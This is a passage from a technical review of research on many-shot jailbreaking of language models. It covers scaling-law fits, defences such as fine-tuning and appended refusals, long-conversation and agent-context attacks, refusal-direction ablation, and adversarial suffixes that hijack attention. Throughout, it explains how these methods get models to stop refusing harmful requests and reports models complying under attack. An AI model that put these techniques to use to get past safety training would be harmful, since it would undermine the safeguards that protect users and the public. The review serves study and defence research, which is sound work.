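where $A$ is a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. A second route leads to the same exponent. Language models usually give some attention to the token that marks the start of the text, and its share of the average also shrinks like $1/n$ as the prompt gets longer.

This derivation shows that averaging alone can produce a power law. But the derivation always gives an exponent of 1, while the measured exponents vary with model size. The researchers didn't look for either mechanism inside a real model.

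### What the shape of the curve can prove

Jailbreaks and harmless tasks follow the same curve. This is consistent with a common mechanism but doesn't establish one, because different processes can produce similar curves. Different curves would have been evidence against a common mechanism.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues fitted four formulas to results from seven Gemma and Llama models on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. Two were the power laws from Anthropic's paper, one was an S-shaped curve, and one came from Bayes' rule. The formulas were hard to tell apart, with average errors between 16.0% and 16.8% of the average probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

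Their Bayesian formula uses the same arithmetic as the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, with two tasks, "answer everything" and "refuse harmful requests", in place of the two components:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{\kappa n}.$$

Here $\rho_+/\rho_-$ is the prior odds in favour of answering, $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of an example under the two tasks, and $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the model learns from each example.

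The advantage of this formula is that its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, and found that the tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but had not stopped the model from learning that behaviour from examples. The formula also made the best forecasts in a test on small models trained on artificial sequences. Fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the simple power law.

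Real curves often rise more gradually than they would if every example multiplied the odds by the same amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore let each new example count for less than the one before. In their model, the logarithm of the odds is

$$b + \gamma N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ reflects the model's initial reluctance, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\beta$ is less than 1. The probability follows an S-shaped curve in $N^\beta$. It passes 50% when the expression reaches zero, at $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/\beta}$ examples.

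The table compares an invented case with $b=-6$, $\gamma=0.75$ and $\beta=0.5$, for which $N^*$ is 64, with the power law from the earlier example.

| Examples | Power law | Belief model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 14% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 37% | 50% |
| 256 | 61% | 99.8% |

The difference would matter to a developer because, under the belief model, a prompt with 16 examples looks fairly safe, while one with 256 almost always jailbreaks the language model.

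Bigelow and colleagues first reproduced Anthropic's many-shot curves on Llama 3.1 8B, then tested their theory on five sets of personality questions. They pushed the language model's internal activations towards or away from each personality with varying strength. Pushing towards a personality reduced the number of examples needed, as the theory predicts if pushing changes the starting odds. For strengths not used in the fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. This is better evidence than a good fit to one curve, because the theory predicted the result of an intervention. But the experiment didn't test forecasts for much longer prompts, and it covered only questions with fixed answer choices.

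In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. With each increase, the activations at the end of the prompt moved further from the region typical of harmful requests and closer to the region typical of harmless ones.

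This drift would explain why the model stops refusing, but the Bayesian accounts also predict a gradual internal change. The mathematical argument for fine-tuning is less convincing. Its main formula assumes that the examples shift the activations as a training step would, which is what the argument needs to show. The formula also divides the shift by the number of examples, so by itself it doesn't explain why the shift should grow with more examples.

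### Which examples matter

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually can't supply examples that already contain it, so Anil and colleagues tested examples on other subjects. Requests for help with deception failed when all the examples concerned discrimination. When the examples came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with examples of deception itself. In most categories, mismatched examples made the attack somewhat less effective, but success still rose with the number of examples. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could be a universal jailbreak. These results fit well with in-context learning, since examples of only one kind of request give little evidence that the assistant answers all kinds.

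Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, dispute this. On Llama and Qwen models, they found no clear advantage for varied subjects. As prompts grew longer, the attack's success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum of 128,000. Harmless examples often worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless filler text on some models. They conclude that a prompt's length matters more than its content.

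However, most of their prompts also contained an instruction to misbehave. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The experiments may therefore show that long prompts make models worse at resisting a malicious instruction, which could be a separate weakness. Length alone can't explain the result on Claude 2.0, where examples about discrimination failed but varied ones succeeded. Kim and colleagues also took their harmful examples from public datasets, and suggest that content new to the models might have had more effect.

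Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested the role of content more directly. They gave four open models up to 128 examples, all showing a helpful answer, and varied the share in which the request was harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance with a new harmful request generally rose with the share of harmful examples. The share wouldn't matter if these models learned only that the assistant complies, so they evidently learn something more specific. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones reduced compliance on Llama and Gemma and made no clear difference on OLMo.

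Two of the other findings are hard for the simple theories to explain. Later examples had more effect than earlier ones, and on Gemma the most and least effective orders differed by up to 35 percentage points, which a formula based only on the number of examples can't account for. On Llama, when all the examples began with "Answer:", 87% of refusals did too. The model had learned the format from the prompt but still refused, so in-context learning can succeed on one feature of the examples and fail on another.

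No mixture or order of examples had much effect on the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel guess that its developers trained it to resist many-shot prompts. If so, training can at least suppress the effect in prompts with up to 128 examples.

### Larger models

Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful response, and their power laws had larger exponents. In the invented example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.75 would bring the response's negative log-likelihood to 1 nat after 16 examples instead of 64. According to Anthropic, larger models are more vulnerable because they tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks. This is worrying because more capable models can also do more harm.

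The paper's own appendix complicates the explanation. On two harmless tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, an older family of Anthropic models followed a combined law for the number of examples $n$ and the number of weights $N$:

$$\text{NLL}(n,N) = C_n\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1+\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}.$$

In the combined law, the exponent for examples, $\alpha_n$, is the same for every model size. A larger model starts from a better position and has a lower floor, but it doesn't learn faster from the examples. The law didn't hold for the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size on in-context learning varies by task, and one can't predict jailbreaks by assuming that larger models always learn faster.

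Size isn't decisive across companies either. Mistral 7B and GPT-4 both adopted the psychopathic answers almost completely. In Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B resisted, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemma 4 31B did not. The result for the Claude 2.0 family is good evidence that size matters when training is similar, but the differences between developers are large enough to hide the effect.

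### Combining the examples with a suffix

Anil and colleagues also combined many-shot jailbreaking with an adversarial suffix. They used GCG, with the settings from the 2023 paper, to optimize the suffix against two safety-trained models. They then added it to the request in every example and to the final request, and compared the results with those for a random suffix.

The GCG suffix made the harmful response far more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it helped much less in long prompts. Adding an agreeable opening to each answer, a technique adapted from Wei and colleagues, made the attack more effective at every prompt length tested.

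The researchers suspected that the suffix's effect depends on its position in the text, since they had optimised it on short prompts. To test this, they optimised another suffix on prompts with ten examples and attached it only to the final request. Its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of examples. This supports their explanation, but the improvement might also come from leaving the suffix out of the examples. Another possibility is that the suffix and the examples have partly the same effect. A suffix that makes the model begin by agreeing adds less once a hundred examples have made agreement likely. Tests of single suffixes can't separate these explanations, because GCG's results vary too much from run to run.

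## 2024 to 2026: attempts to remove the many-shot effect

The surest way to stop many-shot jailbreaking is to limit the context window so that too few examples fit. Developers are reluctant to do this because long windows make models more useful. Anil and colleagues instead tried further training and changes to the prompt, and judged the training by its effect on the power law.

### Why steepness matters more than height

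A defence can change the power law $Cn^{-\alpha}+K$ by raising the height $C$, reducing the exponent $\alpha$ or raising the floor $K$. The table shows the probability of the harmful response, continuing the earlier invented example with $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$.

| Defence | 1 example | 64 examples | 256 examples | 4,096 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 37% | 61% | 88% |
| $C$ doubled to 16 | 0.00001% | 14% | 37% | 78% |
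| $\alpha$ halved to 0.25 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 14% | 37% |

Without a defence, the attacker needs 64 examples to raise the probability of the harmful response to 37%, or 1 nat. Doubling $C$ raises that number to 256, and halving $\alpha$ raises it to 4,096. With only one example, however, doubling $C$ makes the harmful response about 3,000 times less likely, while halving $\alpha$ has no effect. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore choose to double $C$, which is the weaker defence against long prompts.

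Needing four times as many examples is a small obstacle for an attacker with a long context window. At about 340 tokens per example, as in Anthropic's main test, 256 examples take about 87,000 tokens, which many current models accept. Few accept the 1.4 million or so tokens needed for 4,096 examples. The attacker can also lower $C$ again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

Raising the floor would work too. A $K$ of 5 nats would cap the probability at 0.7%.

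### Training that only raised the curve

Anil and colleagues first measured the effect of ordinary safety training by fitting a power law to each snapshot of a model taken during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers rose, so those answers became less likely at every prompt length tested, but the power law's exponent did not fall. The paper's main text describes the change as an increase in the intercept. One caption describes it as a decrease, but the plots also show negative log-likelihood rising.

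Reinforcement learning can also change how spread out a model's probabilities are, much as a temperature setting does, and this alone might have raised the curve. The researchers tested this by varying the temperature of Claude 2.0 from 0.7 to 1.9. The best setting lowered the curve slightly, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

They then trained models on many-shot prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with one to ten examples, in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless. The final answer was always harmless, to teach the model to behave well whatever the examples showed. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Both kinds of training raised the curve but left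 the exponent almost unchanged. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that the training had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

After supervised training, adding more examples of an assistant behaving well no longer made a good answer more likely, presumably because the model now behaved well without them. Adding more harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely. The model seems to have learned to behave better by default, but not to ignore examples that contradict that default.

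Anil and colleagues concluded that this kind of training can't protect a model against arbitrarily long prompts. This is an extrapolation, because they tested the supervised models on at most 30 examples, but it is reasonable, since the attack on Claude 2.0 kept improving up to 205 examples. The curves for harmful requests are also hard to interpret because their values lie between about 250 and 330 nats, a range so narrow that a small change in the exponent is difficult to tell from a change in the floor. The researchers found no significant change in the floor either.

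"Many-shot Jailbreaking" accepts that raising the curve, so that an attack needs more examples to succeed, might be enough for a model with a limited context window. It also leaves open whether a different kind of training could change the exponent, which determines how quickly the attack strengthens as examples are added.

### A flatter curve in 2025

Nina Panickssery, who had worked on the 2024 paper, and Christopher Ackerman got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 shots that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

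They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the operator strips a user's message of the special markers that show who is speaking. An attacker then has to invent labels for the two speakers. Half of the many-shot training prompts used invented labels, so the model learned to resist those as well.

The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate answer after the longest prompts tested, which usually had 48 examples. Each figure is the average from two judge models, which rated 100 answers.

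| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults in reply to harmless questions | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the jailbreaks by itself. Sanitisation was just as good on harmful requests but left most of the insults.

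The slopes are the more important result. A negative slope means that extra examples help the attacker. Fine-tuning changed the slope on insults from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. On harmful requests from the second source, the slope became positive, so extra examples made the harmful answer less likely. But on requests from the same source as the training data, where one would expect the best result, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning and −0.013 with both defences.

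The researchers extended that last line and estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treated this as out of reach because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the length it supports. If the researchers' estimate is right, an attacker could fit enough examples into the prompt.

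The defence did little measurable harm to the model's performance. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and it scored 7.73 out of 10 on a general test of conversation, against 7.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also learned from examples just as well as the original to label the digits in a string as even or odd. This was the comparison's only test of in-context learning, and it resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so it doesn't show that the model can still learn every kind of task from examples. The clearest decline was in long, harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's answers in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The researchers attributed this preference to style.

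They also tried to strengthen the model's representation of who was speaking by adding vectors to its internal activations, but this either had no effect or also disrupted normal behaviour. Another variant also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies. It flattened the curves very well, but they dropped it because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

### What could explain the disagreement

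*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes the flatter slope mainly to the invented labels in the training data. The researchers found that without these labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Varied labels may force a model to recognise the attack's pattern instead of its formatting.

The length of the prompts may matter as much. In 2024 the training prompts had up to ten examples and the test prompts up to 30. In 2025 the test prompts had up to 48 examples, which was within the training range of up to 65. A model may well resist prompts as long as those it was trained on and still be jailbroken by much longer ones, in which case both results are correct.

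The models differed too. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to make sense of invented labels, which would explain why sanitisation worked so well. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels had not changed the exponent and seemed, if anything, to make the attack more effective. Kim and colleagues also note that Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaking when it developed Llama 3.1, so the model already had some training against the attack before researchers tested further defences on it.

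The positive slope also suggests that the fine-tuned model may have learned to treat a long run of bad answers as a sign of an attack. It would then refuse more firmly as the run grew, and still learn normally from harmless examples. That would be a useful defence, but it would depend on the model recognising the attack, and an unfamiliar version might get through. Researchers could check this by training a large model on short many-shot prompts with varied labels and testing it on hundreds of examples, but neither team did so.

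The 2025 finding shows that fine-tuning can change the exponent, at least on one small model and over the range of lengths used in training, so the 2024 finding doesn't establish that this is impossible.

### Adding text to the prompt

An operator can also add text to a prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and prompts with 8 to 205 examples. In one, they put 20 examples of refusals before the attack. With 205 harmful examples, this lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. In the other, they warned the model before the attack that the question might be a trick, and added a short reminder after it. This lowered the rate to 2%.

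The paper describes these questions as requests about deception in its main text, but as covering all categories in its appendix. The appendix is probably right, since the undefended success rate with 205 examples was 73% for deception in the main experiment and averaged 59% over the four categories.

In their summary for general readers, Anil and colleagues credit the fall from 61% to 2% to one of several methods that involve "classification and modification" of the prompt. The experiment in the paper only added warnings to every prompt; it did not test a filter that detects attacks, as that phrase could suggest. Anil and colleagues left the effect on usefulness for later work. A warning before each question might make the model refuse more harmless ones, which would not show up in a test made up entirely of harmful questions.

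Chen and colleagues later found that the position of the added text makes a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 63.5% of requests without a defence. Adding a single example of a refusal reduced this to 58.0% when it was placed at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it was among the harmful examples, and 4.2% when it came after the final request. This may explain the 2024 results, since the 20 refusals came before the attack, while one of the two warnings came after it. It also agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that later examples have more effect than earlier ones.

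This defence added about 0.05 seconds per request and hardly affected harmless use. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions that can look harmful rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. The attack success rate stayed low with up to 256 harmful examples.

These models process each token using only the text before it, so a refusal added after a request can't change how the model represents that request, though it can change what the model writes next. Chen and colleagues therefore can't be quite right that the refusal reverses the push that the harmful examples gave to that representation. They treat examples as training steps, but if the pushes simply added up, 256 harmful examples should outweigh a single refusal. They argue that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training prepared the model for it. A simpler explanation is that the model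 gives most weight to the most recent text.

Their figures should be read with some caution. They give 63.5% in one place as the success rate with 32 harmful examples, and in another as the peak rate, reached with 64. None of the four attacks they tested was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows that every prompt ends with the same refusal could try to work around it.

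Without a defence, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on only about 10% of requests with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of those successes may be judging errors. Yet on one set of requests, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns succeeded every time against GPT-4o. By then, developers had apparently made the basic many-shot attack much weaker without solving the wider problem of harmful influence from earlier text.

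### Long prompts without harmful examples

Two studies found that harmless text of the same length as the harmful examples can have a large effect, though it should have little effect if models learn to comply from those examples.

Kim and colleagues' claim that prompt length matters most rests partly on a test that separated length from the number of examples. They filled the same space with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, and success depended mainly on how many tokens the prompt contained. On Llama models, filling the prompt with copies of a single exchange worked better than using 512 different harmful examples, even when the repeated exchange was harmless. Learning from examples does not easily explain this, because repeated copies add no new information.

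However, these prompts also contained the instruction to misbehave, so they are weak evidence that length alone causes jailbreaks. The researchers also repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been instruction-tuned. Harmful examples made this model more likely to comply and harmless ones did not, as the in-context learning account predicts. The tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Perhaps Meta's training taught the model to resist harmful examples in particular. If so, a defence against one kind of long prompt can leave another kind effective.

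Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, studied long prompts that contained no harmful examples and no instruction to misbehave. They combined each of 80 harmful requests with harmless, educational text on a related subject. The table shows how often the models carried out the request, as judged by a trained classifier, with a many-shot attack for comparison.

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
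|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Harmless text more than doubled the success rate on Llama but had little effect on Gemini, where harmful examples worked much better. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but also became worse at carrying out the request. The many-shot attack did no better than the plain request on Qwen and far worse on Mistral, so this comparison may have used a weak version of the attack.

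The two studies found different effects from irrelevant text. Kim and colleagues found that meaningless filler could work as well as harmful examples. Shah and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B that unrelated web code had much less effect than text on the same subject as the request. The malicious instruction in Kim and colleagues' study may explain the difference, because it already pushed the model to comply and the filler only had to preserve that effect.

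Shah and colleagues also found that the harmless text had much less effect when the request came at the end of the prompt. They suggest that applications for long documents should put the user's request last. The request also comes last in many-shot jailbreaking, so prompt length alone is unlikely to explain why hundreds of harmful examples work so well.

Long prompts therefore seem to weaken refusals in at least two ways. The model imitates the assistant in the harmful examples, and length makes some models less reliable at recognising or refusing a request. In-context learning still explains the attack on Claude 2.0 better than length does. But a many-shot prompt gets longer with each added example, so part of a measured exponent could be an effect of length. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to measure the same harmful answers after equally long prompts of harmless exchanges.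 A defence that only filters out harmful examples would also miss a long prompt that contains none.

### Long conversations

In a real conversation, the earlier answers come from the model itself. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested whether models keep refusing a persistent user. A second copy of each model played the user and pursued a fixed harmful aim. One opening request was for specialised medical advice and the other was about building weapons. The table shows the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe.

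| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The results for GPT-OSS-20B stand out because Dai and Patel had found that up to 128 invented examples of compliance hardly affected it. A model that resists an invented history can evidently still give in to a persistent user. The tests measure different things, though, since the persistent user could respond to what the model had just written.

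The decline doesn't prove that longer conversations weaken a model. If 10% of the conversations that were still safe went wrong at each reply and never recovered, 53% would be safe after six replies and only 0.5% after 51, even though the risk per reply never changed. The real figures after 51 replies were far higher, so either some conversations returned to safe answers or those that stayed safe under the early pressure were more likely to remain safe.

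Salmani and Lewis have some evidence that the conversation history matters. As the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the user's messages safe but fewer of the model's replies. They suggest that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely, and point out that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful aim. The study can't separate the effects of length, persistence and the model's own earlier answers, because it used only two opening requests and one classifier, and had no long harmless conversations for comparison.

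### Long agent sessions

An AI agent's context grows long during normal work, as it reads pages and records the results of its actions. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (*When Refusals Fail*, 2025) tested how context length affects refusals by adding up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful and harmless agent tasks that require several tools. They chose tasks that the models could complete without filler.

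The effect on refusals differed between models. With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1 nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the filler grew. Its final rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but half the starting rate according to the main text, which would be about 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate amounts of filler and more often near the limit of its context window. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high.

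Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast refused less with 200,000 tokens of filler, but it was hardly more dangerous because it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano refused more, and its success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. A refusal rate alone can therefore make an agent that is failing at its tasks look either safe or unsafe. An agent that stays competent in a long session but stops refusing would be more dangerous.

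There is an early sign of this in a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. In initial experiments, Shah and colleagues found that o3 refused a harmful task when they asked for it directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request came within a long record of earlier steps. They give no rates. The record changed the setting of the request as well as the length of the prompt, so o3 may have been responding to its role as an agent in the middle of a job.

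## 2024 to 2026: why different models share the same weakness

A string that gets past refusals on several models must exploit something they have in common. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, suggested that a universal trigger approximates the meaning of the text an attacker wants. They found that GPT-2's internal representations of triggers for racist text were close to those of racist sentences. But GPT-2 was never trained to refuse requests, so their result can't explain how a suffix gets past a refusal. Since 2024, researchers have studied refusal itself by recording the activations of open chat models.

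### The refusal direction

At each layer of a network, the activations for one token are a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether one direction in this space controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the markers that follow the user's message, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

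$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}}\mathbf{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\mathbf{x}.$$

Each combination of layer and marker gives a slightly different $\mathbf{r}$. The researchers tested them all on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

They then altered the activations while the models were running. When they subtracted each activation's component along $\mathbf{r}$, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they added $\mathbf{r}$ instead, the models refused harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed the models' scores on general knowledge and school mathematics.

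These interventions show that the direction causally influences refusal, but its meaning is less certain. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or might not match any concept people have a word for.

The results for Llama 2 also suggest that refusal doesn't depend on the direction alone. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had Meta's default safety prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models' default system prompts, which say almost nothing about safety, made little difference, but further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the contrast with Llama 2.

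### How far a suffix pushes

Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial suffix affects a model's activations along the refusal direction. They gave Qwen 1.8B each of 128 harmful requests three times, once alone, once with a GCG suffix and once with a random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the GCG suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The researchers point out that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

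This invented example has two dimensions instead of thousands. Suppose that in the chatbot that must not spoil detective novels, the average activation is $(5,3)$ for requests for spoilers and $(1,0)$ for harmless requests. The difference is $(4,3)$, which has length 5, so the refusal direction scaled to length 1 is $(0.8, 0.6)$. When a user asks who the murderer is, the activation is $(6,2)$. Its component along the refusal direction is $0.8\times 6 + 0.6\times 2 = 6$. The user then tries two suffixes.

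| Prompt | Activation | Component along refusal | Push away from refusal | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (6, 2) | 6 | – | – |
| With suffix A | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| With suffix B | (3, 6) | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Both suffixes move the activation by a distance of 5. Suffix A moves it most of the way towards the harmless requests, which average 0.8 along the refusal direction. Suffix B moves it perpendicular to that direction, so the refusal signal stays as strong as before.

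*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tests whether the push predicts transfer. For each of four open models, the researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

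They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from three features. The table converts each coefficient into the factor by which the odds of success change when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Sideways shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
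| Request's own alignment with refusal | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| **Variation explained by the features** | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. On Vicuna, the request itself mattered more, and suffixes rarely worked on requests that already pointed strongly towards refusal. On Llama 3.2, the features explained only a fifth of the variation, so most of what makes a suffix work there remains unknown.

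In a separate analysis, similarity of meaning between requests accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one request worked on another. This agrees with the earlier finding in *AnchorRep* that suffixes often transfer better to requests in another category than to others in their own.

A large push is close to being the same thing as a successful jailbreak, which limits what these figures explain. The researchers measured the push at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. A suffix that prevents a refusal will probably have weakened the refusal signal by then, whatever the underlying cause. When they changed the search to reward push directly, the best of six settings raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% of combinations, and two settings lowered it. The push therefore seems to have had a small causal effect in this test.

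The researchers also tested transfer between two of the models. Suffixes made on Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, while those made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often. Llama 3.2 is the harder of the two to jailbreak, so the result resembles the 2026 competition, in which attacks on well-defended models also worked on weaker ones. Larger pushes were again associated with successful transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred in the other direction to analyse.

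### Attention hijacking

A suffix can weaken the refusal signal through attention, the mechanism by which each token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens. Attention heads work in parallel, each giving every earlier token a weight and adding up the weighted contributions. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. These heads normally draw on the harmful request, but with the GCG suffix in place, they drew much more on the suffix and less on the request.

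*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines this effect in the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. A suffix "hijacks" the context when it contributes far more than the rest of the prompt to the activations at the markers just before the answer. To measure this, the researchers took the total attention output $Y$ at the last marker and the part $Y_T$ that comes from some stretch of text $T$. They then computed how much of the total the stretch supplies:

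$$D_T = \frac{Y_T\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all the stretches in a prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other additions, including random text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all the output and the harmful request almost none.

Two experiments indicate that this flow of information makes the attack work. In the first, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, and the attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped an attack only occasionally. In the second, they took 300 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair contained the same request but only one had succeeded as an attack. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful prompt into the failed one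 turned most of the failures into successes.

Hijacking also helps to explain why some suffixes work on many requests, though it leaves a lot unexplained. In the layer where the correlation was strongest, the strength of hijacking had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked, across 350 suffixes. The relationship held even among attempts that ended in a refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

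The researchers also tested weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the markers. This cut GCG's success rate on a set of difficult prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on general tests fell by at most about two percentage points.

Hijacking and the refusal direction can be understood as two stages of one process. If the request contributes almost nothing at the markers, little there can produce a refusal signal. The model can still answer the request, presumably because each token of the answer can draw on it directly. The link between the two stages is an inference, because the researchers mainly measured how much the suffix contributes and did not work out how this relates to the refusal direction.

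*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence from 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness represented at the request and refusal at the markers that follow it. A jailbreak therefore seems able to suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

Hijacking can't explain every jailbreak, because the hand-written one in the comparison showed much less of it. Many-shot prompts may instead have a similar effect through the gradual drift towards harmless-looking activations that Chen and colleagues measured.

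### One direction or several

The models in these experiments were mostly small, and results for larger ones are mixed. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that removing a single direction from an open model with 320 billion weights cut its refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests. The model still refused some requests in a few categories.

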